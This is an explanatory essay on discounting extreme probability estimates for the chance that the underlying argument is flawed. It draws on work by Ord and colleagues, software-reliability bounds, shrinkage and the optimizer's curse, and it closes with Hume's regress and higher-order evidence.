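# How Far to Discount Confident Probability Estimates from Abstract Arguments

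## What a stated probability leaves out

A probability derived from an argument holds only if the argument is sound. Scientists who estimate the chance of a rare disaster, and forecasters who call an outcome almost certain, rely on theories, models and calculations, any of which may be wrong. When the stated probability is very close to 0 or 1, the chance of such an error can matter more than anything in the argument. Discounting an estimate means adjusting it to allow for that chance, and it is hard to know by how much.

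Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) begin *Probing the Improbable* with a hypothetical scientific report that puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. They argue that taking this figure at face value is naive, because the people who wrote the report are fallible. The report's argument may look watertight, but we would expect many hidden flaws among a billion arguments that looked watertight, so the chance of a flaw in this one may well be far above one in a billion.

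Probability here means degree of belief, or how strongly a person expects something on a scale from 0 to 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* describes the traditional way to define this number through betting. Under this definition, someone believes a claim to degree 0.2 if 20 cents is the price at which they would as readily buy as sell a bet that pays a dollar if the claim is true. Odds express the same information as the probability that the claim is true divided by the probability that it is false, so 0.2 becomes odds of 1 to 4. A person's degrees of belief are well calibrated if they match how often things happen, so nine in ten of the events they give 90% should occur.

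A starting estimate often comes from a reference class, a set of past cases similar enough to the present one that their success rate is a useful guide. Choosing the class is rarely straightforward. A man's estimated chance of living to 80 depends on whether he is grouped with males, non-smokers or philosophy professors. The same problem arises with a risk report, which can be grouped with published papers, physics calculations or perhaps documents written to reassure people.

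### The formula

Write X for the catastrophe and A for the report's argument being sound. Then ¬A stands for argument failure, a flaw serious enough that nobody can rely on the figure any longer. What the report supplies is P(X|A), the probability of X given A, or the internal probability. The reader wants P(X), the overall probability. The rules of probability connect them:

P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|¬A)P(¬A)

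The first product covers the case in which the argument is sound and the second the case in which it is flawed. P(X|¬A) is the fallback probability, the chance of the catastrophe if the argument turns out to be no good. Ord and colleagues fill in the terms with illustrative values. The argument looks very solid, so they put the chance of a flaw at one in a thousand. They also suppose that the catastrophe is unlikely even if the argument fails, and make the fallback probability one in a thousand too. That gives

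P(X) = (10⁻⁹ × 0.999) + (10⁻³ × 10⁻³) ≈ 1.001 × 10⁻⁶

or just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. Nearly all of the total comes from the second product, to which the report's own calculation contributes nothing.

Both "one in a thousand" figures are guesses. Ord and colleagues concede that these terms, especially the fallback probability, mostly can't be estimated accurately. They claim only that crude values are enough to change how a reader should treat certain risk estimates. Holding both guesses fixed and varying the report's figure shows which ones.

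| Internal probability | Overall probability |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | just under 1 in 10 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 in a million | about 2 in a million |
| 1 in a billion | about 1 in a million |
| 0 ("impossible") | 1 in a million |

Allowing for error in the argument barely changes moderate estimates. Far below one in a million, however, extra zeros in the stated probability make almost no difference, and even a demonstration that X is impossible leaves the overall probability at one in a million, because the demonstration might be wrong. Whether this matters depends on the stakes. An additional one-in-a-million chance of a billion deaths amounts to a thousand expected deaths, while the same increase in the risk of a house fire would not justify an afternoon's work to prevent it. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) applies the same reasoning to courts,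 which should ask how likely an assessment is to be wrong when it reports a tiny risk.

A report can reduce doubt about its argument by giving a second, independent argument for the same conclusion. It cannot remove the doubt, because allowing for an argument's possible failure requires a further argument. The same reasoning applies to the paper that proposed it. Ord and colleagues suppose there is a 90% chance that they are mistaken and that readers should take safety reports at face value. The other 10% is the chance that a reported risk of one in a billion should be treated as one in a million. The combined estimate is 0.9 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.1 × 10⁻⁶, or about one in ten million, which is still a hundred times the reported risk.

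If the catastrophe did happen, the formula and the numbers above would give odds of about 999 to 1 that the argument was flawed, rather than that a one-in-a-billion accident had occurred. A real case arose in finance in August 2007. Goldman Sachs's flagship hedge fund had lost 27% of its value since the start of the year, and the bank's chief financial officer, David Viniar, spoke of "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". A standard deviation, or sigma, measures how far a quantity typically strays from its average. *How Unlucky is 25-Sigma?* (Dowd, Cotter and colleagues, 2008) calculates that if daily losses follow the bell curve, one loss of that size should occur about once in 10¹³⁵ years. The universe is roughly 10¹⁰ years old, so even a crude estimate of the chance that the model was wrong is enough to show that a bad model is the far more likely explanation.

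The case illustrates the mechanism well, but it is weak evidence about how often careful arguments fail, because the bell curve was already a poor description of markets. Armstrong (2014), in *When the uncertainty about the model is higher than the uncertainty in the model*, made the same use of the crash of 19 October 1987, when the Dow Jones index fell 22.61% in a day, apparently a 20-sigma event. A commenter replied that the chart of some 24,000 daily changes since 1915 showed about 28 moves of 4.5 sigma or more, where the bell curve allows roughly one. The commenter added that anyone could have seen the misfit by 1922. For a model like that, P(¬A) was already close to 1 before the crash, rather than one in a thousand.

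### Theory, model and calculation

Ord and colleagues divide an argument into its theory, model and calculations to make P(A) easier to estimate. For the chance that a particular asteroid hits the Earth, the theory is Newtonian mechanics or general relativity. The model applies that theory to measured positions, velocities and masses, and involves choices about what to leave out, such as the other planets or the asteroid's inner structure. The calculations use the model to produce a probability. The theory and model need only be adequate, meaning that they predict the relevant features as precisely as the question requires. Newtonian mechanics is false but adequate for many purposes, though not for predicting the orbits of electrons.

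With T, M and C for an adequate theory, an adequate model and correct calculations, the chance that the argument is sound becomes

P(A) = P(T) × P(M|T) × P(C)

on the assumption that slips in calculation are independent of the other two. An analyst who is 99% sure of the theory, 95% sure of the model given the theory and 99% sure of the calculations should be about 93% sure of the whole.

Lord Kelvin's estimate of the age of the Earth was wrong because it rested on an incomplete theory. He used the planet's temperature and the conduction of heat to calculate an age of 20 to 40 million years, less than a hundredth of the modern figure. Radioactive decay, which heats the Earth from within, was unknown at the time. A geologist who left it out today would be making a modelling error, as Ord and colleagues point out, so the line between theoretical and modelling errors shifts with what people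 know. Modelling is also the stage most open to wishful thinking, because someone who hopes to show that a technology is safe, or dangerous, has many small choices to make and can drift towards the desired answer without noticing.

Calculation errors are more mundane. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used Imperial units where another expected metric. A search routine in Java's standard libraries had a bug that nobody found for nine years and that affected only very large lists. Writers on improbable events make such errors too. Armstrong gives the probability of a 20-sigma event as around 10⁻⁵⁰, but under a bell curve it is about 3 × 10⁻⁸⁹, according to Dowd and colleagues' table. Dowd and colleagues drop a percent sign when they calculate the chance of two 25-sigma days in a row. Neither error undermines the argument it appears in, which only needs the probability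 to be extremely small.

Risk analysts more often sort their doubts into parameter uncertainty and model uncertainty, which leaves a good deal out. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission defines both terms in its guidance on probabilistic risk assessment, an engineering method that lists the ways a system can fail, estimates the probability of each and combines them into a total. Parameter uncertainty concerns input values, such as a component's failure rate. Analysts express it as a spread of values and carry that spread through the calculation. Model uncertainty arises when several approaches compete and none is clearly more correct than the others. An analyst who adopts a "consensus model", which has a published basis, has been peer reviewed and is widely accepted, essentially no longer has to address model uncertainty. The physics behind Kelvin's estimate might well have qualified as a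 consensus model. Neither category covers mistakes such as a wrong unit or a software bug.

The NRC also recognises completeness uncertainty, which covers sources of risk missing from the PRA. Analysts can put bounds on the omissions they know of, but according to the agency's guidance, unknown failure modes "cannot be addressed analytically". The agency relies on safety margins, layers of defence and monitoring to cope with them. This is a reasonable way to run a power plant, but it does not help a reader decide how much to trust a published figure. A reader who ignores the missing risk is treating it as zero.

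### Confidence inside and outside an argument

Scott Alexander's *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* (2010) draws the same distinction with an example from the other end of the probability scale. A polling website's model gives the incumbent in an election a better than 999,999,999 in a billion chance of winning, and the reader knows nothing else about the race. Alexander would still be much less confident that the incumbent will win, because more than once in a billion times a political scientist gets hopelessly confused, a programmer leaves in a ruinous bug, or a staff member swaps the two candidates when posting the result. The model's figure is the confidence level inside the argument, while the overall probability a person should assign, the confidence level outside it, also depends on how much they trust the model.

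Errors can run either way, and a bug might have hidden the incumbent's true chance of 999,999,999,999 in a trillion. Alexander argues that a flaw should still move the reader's belief back towards the prior, the degree of belief a person holds before the evidence arrives. Knowing nothing, the reader would have called the race 50–50, and only strong information could justify moving far from there. A flaw weakens that information. Suppose that the figure of 999,999,999 in a billion came from someone who had hallucinated an angel announcing it. Nobody would accept the figure on the grounds that the angel was as likely to be too low as too high.

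How much the estimate changes depends on what the person would believe without the argument. If the model has a 1% chance of being worthless and the fallback probability is 50%, the incumbent's chance of losing rises from one in a billion to about one in 200. Alexander notes that incumbents in the US Congress win around 90% of the time, and a fallback based on that rate puts the chance of losing at about one in a thousand.

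Errors also fail to cancel when they are equally likely to raise or lower the odds by the same factor. Suppose a faulty model gives the challenger a one-in-a-billion chance, and it is as likely to have overstated the incumbent's odds by a factor of 1,000 as to have understated them by that factor. The challenger's chance is then either one in a million or one in a trillion, which averages to about one in two million, 500 times the model's estimate. Ord and colleagues make this point about catastrophes, noting that when an argument gives an extremely low probability, practically any estimate used in case the argument is flawed will be higher.

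A fair lottery is an exception. If a billion people hold one ticket each, Bob's chance of winning is one in a billion, and nobody needs to raise that figure in case they have misunderstood how lotteries work, because it already matches the prior. With no grounds for favouring any player, a person spreads belief evenly over all of them. Philosophers call this rule the principle of indifference and dispute it, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* records. The organisers may have rigged the draw, but they are no more likely to have rigged it for Bob than for anyone else, so the fallback probability is also one in a billion, and the formula returns one in a billion whatever the chance of a flaw. The exception is narrower than it looks, though. Alexander imagines a commissioner who decides that everyone is a winner and splits the jackpot a billion ways. If there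 is even a one-in-a-million chance of that, and a share counts as a win, it accounts for nearly all of Bob's probability of winning.

One objection is that this kind of doubt would forbid everything, even dropping a pencil, since nobody can prove that a dropped pencil will not end the world. Ord and colleagues reply that no plausible mechanism connects the two, so holding on to the pencil seems just as likely to end the world, and the risks balance. The reply is weaker where people can describe a mechanism, even a doubtful one, because the doubt then counts more against one choice than the other.

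The formula lowers estimates that are near 1. If an argument puts the probability of an event at 99.9%, and a reader thinks the argument has a 10% chance of being flawed and the event has a 30% chance of happening if it is, the overall probability is about 93%. The chance that the event does not happen rises from one in a thousand to about one in fourteen.

Alexander found an extreme example in an online discussion of creationism. One writer calculated the chance that the 60,000 proteins of a living cell would assemble by accident, and concluded that the odds in favour of a divine creator were 1 followed by 4,478,296 zeros, to 1. Alexander grants that the arithmetic is probably right. But the calculation covers only one kind of random assembly, while the conclusion was about whether life could arise without God by any route. If the writer had allowed a one-in-a-thousand chance that the calculation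 did not apply, and given a creator even odds in that case, the overall odds would have fallen to about 2,000 to 1.

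## The mathematics of doubting an argument

Every argument has a limit on the odds it can support. Once the creationist's odds had come down to about 2,000 to 1, another million zeros in the calculation would not have raised them. There are several ways to work out where the limit lies, but each requires at least one number that nobody can measure.

### Floors and ceilings

The first product in the formula for P(X), which is P(X|A)P(A), cannot be less than zero. Dropping it leaves a floor under the overall probability:

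P(X) ≥ P(X|¬A)P(¬A)

The same step gives a ceiling when applied to the event not happening. If the argument is flawed, the event fails to happen with probability 1 − P(X|¬A). The overall chance that it does not happen is therefore at least that number times P(¬A), and

P(X) ≤ 1 − [1 − P(X|¬A)]P(¬A)

| Chance of a flaw | Fallback probability | Floor | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.0001% | 99.9001% |
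| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 | 0.01% | 99.91% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 2 | 0.05% | 99.95% |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.001% | 99.001% |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 | 0.1% | 99.1% |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 2 | 0.5% | 99.5% |
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.01% | 90.01% |
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 | 1% | 91% |
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 2 | 5% | 95% |

A 10% chance that an argument is flawed always narrows the range of possible final probabilities by ten percentage points. The fallback probability, which applies if the argument is flawed, determines how much each end of the range moves. If it is 50%, the range runs from 5% to 95%. If it is one in 1,000, nearly all ten points come off the top. This gives a quick consistency check. Someone who puts an event at 99% and also grants a 10% chance that the supporting argument is flawed must think the event at least 90% likely without the argument, which few people who state such figures would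 accept.

Someone could in principle estimate the chance that an argument is flawed by collecting similar arguments and counting the failures. The fallback probability is harder to estimate because it is the probability of a single event, often of a kind that has never happened, given that the argument has failed in some way nobody has identified.

### How far an argument can shift the odds

A reader can also treat an argument as a report from a fallible instrument, such as a smoke alarm that sometimes goes off when there is no fire. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating beliefs on evidence, then says how much the report is worth:

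odds after = odds before × P(argument appears | conclusion true) ÷ P(argument appears | conclusion false)

Let e be the probability that an equally convincing argument would have turned up even if its conclusion were false. The probability of such an argument turning up if the conclusion were true is at most 1, so the argument can multiply the odds of its conclusion by at most 1/e.

Suppose a reader starts with odds of 1 to 9 on the conclusion, or 10%, and sets e at 1%. The argument can raise those odds to at most 100 to 9, or about 92%. This limit is the same whether the argument's own calculation puts the conclusion at 99% or 99.9999%, unless the more extreme figure is also harder to produce for a false conclusion. If the reader starts with odds of 1 to 999, the same argument can raise the probability to at most about 9%.

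*Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* gives a similar rule, that an argument with a 99% chance of being sound can lower a probability by at most a factor of 100. This follows from the floor if the fallback probability equals the reader's prior probability. But the 1% in that rule is P(¬A), the share of flawed arguments among those a reader meets. Even when the two values are equal, this is a different quantity from e, the share of false conclusions for which somebody produces a convincing argument.

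These quantities can differ. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 claims are true, and that there is a convincing argument for every true claim and for 1% of the 900 false ones. Of these 109 convincing arguments, nine, or 8%, have false conclusions. People also argue badly for true claims, so suppose that 20 of the arguments for true claims are flawed as well. Then 29 of the 109 arguments are flawed and P(¬A) is 27%, although e is still 1% and the conclusion is still 92% likely to be true. If 500 of the 1,000 claims had been true, only about 1% of the convincing arguments would have had false conclusions.

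Measuring e would require knowing how many convincing arguments people produce for false conclusions, including arguments that nobody has yet refuted, so in practice people guess. *The false confidence theorem and Bayesian reasoning*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, shows how much a guess can matter, using an example from the dispute over the origin of COVID-19. Rootclaim, a group that publishes probabilistic analyses of contested questions, counted one feature of the virus's genome as 20 times likelier if the virus had leaked from a laboratory than if it had not. The figure depended on a guess that researchers adding such a feature would do it in that particular way 10% of the time. If the true frequency is one in 1,000, the feature is instead about five times likelier without a leak, and the final odds are off by the same factor of 100 as the guess.

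A reader who is unsure of e can average over its possible values, but large values dominate the average, so the possibility of a small e helps little unless the reader can rule out a large one. If e is equally likely to be 1% or 50%, the average is 25.5%, and the argument can multiply the odds by a little less than four. The reader who began at 10% then reaches only about 30%.

### A conservative bound from software reliability

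Engineers who assess safety-critical software have dealt with this problem in a stricter form. They want to know the probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that a system fails when it has to act. During the licensing of Sizewell B, a British nuclear reactor, in the early 1990s, its software protection system was originally meant to fail no more than once in 10,000 demands. Experts could not agree that the evidence supported this. A wider review found that one in 1,000 would be enough, partly because a simpler hardware system backed up the software, and the regulators accepted the lower standard. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems*, recall that the reasoning at one stage seemed to be roughly that, because people were fairly confident of one in 10,000, one in 1,000 was cautious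 enough to treat as true.

They worked out when such reasoning is valid. Suppose an expert has confidence 1 − x that the failure probability is at most y, and will commit to nothing else. The most pessimistic beliefs consistent with this put the whole of 1 − x at exactly y, and the remaining x on a system that fails every time. The chance of failure on the next demand is then

(1 − x) × y + x × 1 = x + y − xy

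If an expert is 99% confident in a failure rate of one in 10,000, the doubt x is 0.01, the failure rate y is 0.0001, and the total is 0.010099. The lowest failure rate the expert can safely claim is therefore about 1%, a hundred times the original estimate. To safely claim a rate of one in 1,000, the expert would need 99.91% confidence in the estimate of one in 10,000. Doubt and failure rate affect the total in the same way, but in realistic cases the doubt is much larger.

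The bound is the basic formula with the fallback probability set to 1. It differs from the floor in direction, since it gives the highest probability compatible with the expert's statement, and nobody need believe that the true figure is that high. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, allow for a milder worst case. If engineers are 99% sure that a system fails at most once in a billion demands, and certain that it fails no more than once in 1,000, the bound is

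0.99 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.01 × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁵

or ten thousand times the official claim. Proving a still lower failure rate at the same level of confidence would barely change it.

It is more useful to work on the fallback, which limits the risk if the main argument is wrong. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, supposes that 90% of newly certified airliner models have an accident probability of at most one in ten million per flight, while the other 10% have a probability of one in 100. A passenger on a new model then accepts a risk of up to about one in 1,000. If the manufacturer can also show, from separate facts, that the risk is no more than one in 10,000 even if the main claim is wrong, the bound drops to about one in 100,000. Strigini calls this second claim a backup claim and notes that safety analyses often contain the material for one without using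 it.

Successful operation also lowers the bound, and the earliest successes lower it most. A system that always fails cannot survive even one demand, so a single success rules out that worst case and the pessimist must assume a less extreme one. Bishop and colleagues (2011) consider an expert who is 99% confident that the failure rate is at most one in 2,000, or 0.05%.

| Demands without a failure | Highest failure probability consistent with the expert's belief |
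|---|---|
| 0 | 1.05% |
| 1 | 0.30% |
| 10 | 0.085% |
| 50 | 0.057% |
| 1,000 | 0.0504% |

The bound never falls below the expert's original 0.05%, however many successes there are, because the pessimist puts all the favourable belief at exactly that value. An expert can get a lower bound by giving some initial probability to the system having no faults. If that probability is one half, 1,000 successes bring the bound to about 0.019%.

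None of this applies to an event that can happen only once, since there are no earlier demands to survive. The calculation also still begins with somebody's stated confidence. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini want companies and regulators to study how often safety claims have proved wrong, and how badly, so that evidence supports the confidence figure. The backup claim can also be wrong, perhaps for the same reason as the main one.

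### Two arguments for the same conclusion

A second argument helps only to the extent that it fails on different occasions from the first. Suppose that each of two arguments has a 1% chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001

or 0.01%. Now suppose that a tenth of each argument's failures come from a shared cause, such as a mistaken theory on which both rely. The shared cause has a probability of 0.001, and each argument has a further 0.009 chance of failing on its own. The chance that both fail becomes

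0.001 + 0.009² ≈ 0.00108

or about 0.11%, eleven times the independent figure. Nearly all of it comes from the shared cause. A third argument that relies on the same theory would bring the total down to 0.1%, and a hundred more would bring it no lower.

Safety engineers call an argument "multi-legged" when separate bodies of evidence support one claim. In *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims*, Bloomfield and Littlewood (2004) define independence so that two independent arguments, each justifying 90% confidence, would together justify 99%. They doubt that arguments are often independent in this sense. If engineers discover that their tests did not represent real operating conditions, they should trust their other assumptions less too, because the discovery suggests they understand the system less well than they thought.

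The same paper shows how quickly a second argument loses its benefit when its assumptions overlap with the first's. Take an argument from testing whose assumptions have a 10% chance of being false and whose evidence leaves 10% doubt even if they are true. If false assumptions make the argument worthless, the total doubt is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19, so confidence is 81%. Adding a similar argument raises confidence to 89.1% if both sets of assumptions are false 1% of the time, as independence would imply. It raises confidence to 85.5% if both are false 5% of the time, and has no effect if they are always false together. A different type of argument, such as a mathematical proof that the software meets its specification, helps more because a valid proof does not depend on how many tests anyone ran. If the specification has a 10% chance of being wrong and this doubt is independent of the doubts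 about testing, adding the proof raises confidence to 98.1%.

Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, model this pairing of tests and proof in more detail. In their example, the claim is that a system fails less than once in 1,000 demands. The system has passed 4,602 tests without a failure, and engineers have also verified it against its specification, but there is a 20% chance that the specification is wrong. The tests depend on an "oracle", which decides whether each result is correct and may itself be wrong. If the oracle is reliable in every case where the specification is wrong, the doubt left in the claim is 0.022%. If the oracle is wrong in all those cases, the doubt is 9.8%, more than 400 times as much, even though the test results, the proof and the 20% are unchanged.

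With other starting beliefs, tests alone and verification alone each leave 12% doubt. Using both lowers the doubt to 4.5%, which is still higher than the 1.4% given by multiplying the two doubts.

Littlewood and Wright also found that good results can lower confidence. One imaginary expert begins 99.6% sure of the claim, sees 17,921 tests without a failure, and ends up 66.8% sure. The expert had expected about seven failures in that many tests. Seeing none suggests that the oracle is missing them, so the expert's probability that the oracle is faulty rises from 0.6% to 47%. Littlewood and Wright found these values by numerical search and take no position on whether real experts hold such beliefs. The logic is still sound, and it applies to any body of evidence that agrees better than it should.

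Nobody can count how often two particular arguments fail together, so a reader who calls them independent is usually making a guess that favours the conclusion.

### Errors over a chain of steps

Many abstract arguments are chains in which each step relies on the ones before. If each step has probability p of containing an error, independently of the others, the chance of at least one error in n steps is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For 20 steps at 1% each, that is

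1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.18

or 18%. At 5% a step it is 64%. Independence matters less here than it does for parallel arguments, at least as a check on the worst case. However the errors are related, the chance of at least one cannot exceed the sum of the separate chances, which is 20%. If they all occur together or not at all, it falls to 1%.

Ord and colleagues suggest one error in 1,000 as a reasonable rate for simple calculations, based on the errors hospital staff make with drug doses. At that rate, a chain of 100 calculations has about a 10% chance of containing an error, and a chain of 700 has about a 50% chance. But the rate is extrapolated from drug dosing, and a computer model may involve millions of operations that are hardly independent of one another.

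An argument can contain an error and still reach a true conclusion, so an 18% chance of an error doesn't mean an 18% chance that the conclusion is false. Some errors are harmless, such as a wrong constant in a calculation with plenty of margin, and others can be fixed without changing the result. Even when an error can't be fixed, the conclusion may be true for another reason. For example, physicists found a gap in a simple argument that the Large Hadron Collider was safe, then reached the same conclusion with a different argument.

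The chance that the conclusion is false also depends on the share of errors serious enough to make the argument fail, and on the fallback probability, which is the chance that the conclusion is true even if the argument fails. Suppose that one error in five is that serious. Each step then has a 0.2% chance of a serious error, and 20 steps have a 3.9% chance of at least one. If the fallback probability is 50%, the conclusion is false about 2% of the time, a ninth of the original figure. If the fallback probability is near zero, the conclusion is false nearly 4% of the time. The share of errors that are serious depends on how the argument is built, so it can't be worked out from a general error rate for the field. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, offer a method that calculates confidence from the way an argument divides its main claim into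 smaller ones, but the user still has to estimate the confidence in each part.

### Shrinkage and the optimizer's curse

So far an argument has been either sound or worthless. Many estimates are neither, and are simply imprecise. The usual correction is shrinkage, which moves an estimate part of the way towards a prior. When the true values in some group and the errors in measuring them both follow bell curves, the best estimate is

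prior average + k × (estimate − prior average), with k = τ² ÷ (τ² + σ²)

Here τ is the spread of the true values and σ is the typical size of an error. If charitable programmes yield on average 10 units of benefit per dollar, with a spread of 5, and an analyst's typical error is 10, then k is 25 ÷ 125, or 0.2. An estimate of 15 shrinks to 11, a correction of 4 units, while an estimate of 60 shrinks to 20, a correction of 40. The second correction is larger because the estimate is further from the prior average, not because the analyst's work was worse.

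Assuming bell curves leads the reader to discount extreme estimates too little if the analyst occasionally makes an enormous mistake, because an extreme estimate is then likely to be one of those mistakes. Beyond a certain point, a higher estimate should move the reader less, and an extreme enough estimate should hardly move the reader at all.

Picking the option with the highest estimate makes disappointment more likely, because it favours options that were overestimated by chance. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gives a simple example with three options, all truly worth zero. The estimates are unbiased, with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three averages 0.85, so someone who chooses that option and takes its estimate at face value will be disappointed by 0.85 on average. The disappointment grows with the number of options and reaches about two standard deviations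 with 30 (Muehlhauser, 2011, *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*).

Real differences between the options reduce the effect, because the option chosen is then often the best one. Smith and Winkler's paper overstated this reduction, which their 2007 correction attributes to a simulation error. The expected disappointment is 0.54, not 0.22, when the true values are one unit apart, and 0.07, not zero, when they are three units apart. Disappointment still shrinks as the options move apart, but anyone who used the original numbers would have corrected too little.

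Smith and Winkler's remedy is to shrink every estimate towards a prior before choosing. Coverage Critic's *The optimizers curse wrong way reductions* (2019) traces the same advice in philanthropy to Luke Muehlhauser and to Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. Karnofsky objected to ranking donations by an explicit formula full of guesses. Very high returns are rare, so a shaky calculation that produces one should count for little. He thought most people who believed they had adjusted conservatively had not adjusted nearly enough. He also doubted that anyone could usually make the adjustment by formal calculation.

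Abstract arguments have usually also been selected before they reach a reader, because people pass on the striking ones. Suppose 20 people try to build a case for a false conclusion, and each has a 1% chance of producing something convincing. The chance that at least one succeeds is 18%, by the same arithmetic as for the 20-step chain. A reader who sees only the success should set e at 18%. The argument can then shift the odds at most about fivefold, instead of a hundredfold. Starting from odds of 1 to 9, it can raise the reader's probability to at most 38%, instead of 92%.

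An extreme probability can be a sign of a flawed argument. Suppose that 90% of arguments in some field are sound, and that one in 100 sound arguments gives a probability above 99.9%. Suppose also that one in five flawed arguments does so, because overlooking a possibility tends to push the result towards certainty. Among 1,000 arguments, nine sound ones and 20 flawed ones then give such a figure. An argument with a figure this extreme therefore has a 69% chance of being flawed, compared with 10% for arguments in the field overall. These numbers are invented, but an extreme figure makes a flaw more likely wherever flawed arguments produce such figures at a higher rate than sound ones do.

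Shrinkage depends heavily on τ and σ. If the typical error were 5 instead of 10, the programme's estimate of 60 would shrink to 35 rather than 20. When there are many comparable estimates, statisticians can work out the spread from the group itself. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, notes that Smith and Winkler took this "hierarchical" approach, as did a separate paper a year later. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2025) applies shrinkage to batches of randomised experiments. A one-off argument about an unprecedented event has no comparable group from which to work out the spread.

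A badly chosen prior can make an estimate worse. In *Reversing the Stein Effect*, Perlman and Chaudhuri (2012) examine statisticians who lack reliable knowledge of the true value and shrink their data towards a point picked by looking at those same data. Their error will probably be larger than if they had left the data alone. A reader who chooses a fallback probability after seeing the argument's answer runs a similar risk.

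A low prior can also give false reassurance. *The false confidence theorem and Bayesian reasoning* describes two satellites that appear to be on a collision course. As the tracking data get worse, the calculated probability of a collision eventually falls, because two satellites on more or less random paths will almost certainly miss each other. The essay treats this as a serious fault, since poor data do not make satellites safer. Several commenters disagreed, arguing that most pairs of satellites never collide, so a low probability is correct for someone who knows almost nothing about a particular pair, and the sensible response is to get better data. Another commenter accepted the mathematics but warned that, in practice, the control room cannot tell from the number alone whether a 99.9% chance of safety comes from precise tracking or from hardly any tracking at all.

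## Whether doubt about one's own reasoning should lower confidence

The formulas above assume that people who doubt their own reasoning should be less confident in its conclusion. Some philosophers disagree, partly because it is hard to say where the doubt should stop. If we should discount an argument because its author is fallible, we should also discount the author's estimate of their own fallibility, and any check on that estimate.

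### Hume's regress

Hume argues in *Of scepticism with regard to reason*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), that even belief in a mathematical proof is a matter of probability, because people can make mistakes in applying infallible rules. A mathematician trusts a new proof more each time he goes over it, and more still when his friends approve of it. A careful person therefore corrects a first judgement with a second, about how often their judgement has been right in the past. The second judgement may also be wrong, so it needs a third, and so on. Hume thought that each correction must lower the probability further, "till at last there remain nothing of the original probability". He thought nobody could actually give up their beliefs as a result, and took this as evidence that belief depends more on custom and feeling than on reasoning.

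Many commentators have reconstructed the argument as a multiplication. Someone who is 90% sure at every level has 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% after two levels, 35% after ten and almost nothing after a hundred. Atkinson and Peijnenburg (2020), in *Till at last there remain nothing*, show that this leaves out half of the calculation. They imagine a mathematician, Maurice, who adds up the numbers from 1 to 1,000 by hand and gets 500,500. Write X for the total being right, and B for Maurice being at least 75% reliable at such sums. Then

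P(X) = P(X|B)P(B) + P(X|¬B)P(¬B)

Multiplication leaves out the second product. Like the fallback term in the basic formula, that product covers the possibility that Maurice is less reliable than he thinks but still gets the total right, perhaps because two mistakes cancelled out.

Suppose that the total is 90% likely to be right if B is true and 50% likely if B is false. If Maurice is certain of B, he should be 90% confident in the total. If he has the same kind of doubt about B, then B gets 90% and the total gets

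(0.9 × 0.9) + (0.5 × 0.1) = 0.86

Further levels of doubt, with the same two values at each level, have less and less effect.

| Levels of doubt | Multiplication only | Full formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% |
| 2 | 81% | 86% |
| 3 | 73% | 84.4% |
| 5 | 59% | 83.5% |
| 10 | 35% | 83.33% |
| No limit | 0% | 83.33...%, or 5/6 |

Each correction is 0.4 times the size of the one before, so even an endless series adds up to less than seven percentage points. Nothing at the higher levels can take the total's probability below 50%, which is its probability if B is false. With some other values, the corrections raise confidence. If the two conditional probabilities are 80% and 30%, and Maurice starts each calculation at 50% on the highest level, his confidence in the total rises from 55% towards 60% as he adds levels.

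Hume may have meant something slightly different by "nothing". Millican, in *Hume's Pivotal Argument, and His Supposed Obligation of Reason*, reads Hume's zero as having no opinion either way, which is 50% on the modern scale. Maurice would end up at 50% if a mistake at any higher level made the judgement directly below it certainly false, because his confidence in B would then fall to zero. But misjudging one's own reliability does not make one unreliable. A determined sceptic could also doubt the 90% and the 50%, but would need a reason to think the errors in them are all in the same direction.

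Millican's main objection is that nobody has to start the regress. Suppose someone has solved a quadratic equation, will lose $1,000 if the answer is wrong, and can buy insurance. If they have solved 95% of such equations correctly in the past, the insurance is worth $50. Checking those records again might show that the true rate was 97%, which should make them more confident, as Thomas Reid objected to Hume in 1785. A third level of correction is useful only to someone who has evidence for it. If their past estimates of their own reliability had regularly been three points too high, they should lower the 95% to 92% and pay up to $80. Few people keep even that kind of record, and at higher levels they have no basis for a correction. Hume left the argument out of his *Enquiry* of 1748, and Millican suspects he had noticed the problem when he tried to think of examples.

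### Evidence about one's own reasoning

Hume's second level, where people do have evidence, is now a subject of its own. Christensen's *Formulating Independence* describes higher-order evidence as evidence about how reliable one's thinking on a topic is likely to be. For example, someone might draw a conclusion from statistics and then learn that they are bad at statistical reasoning.

The standard example comes from the philosopher Adam Elga. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence* gives a version in which a pilot, Aisha, works out from her gauges and maps that she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii. Her evidence makes this 99% likely. She then notices that she is flying high enough to risk hypoxia, a lack of oxygen that impairs reasoning while leaving people feeling clear-headed. Pilots who do such calculations at that altitude get the right answer only half the time.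 Her altitude is not evidence of how much fuel is in the tank, but it would still be reckless of her to fly on.

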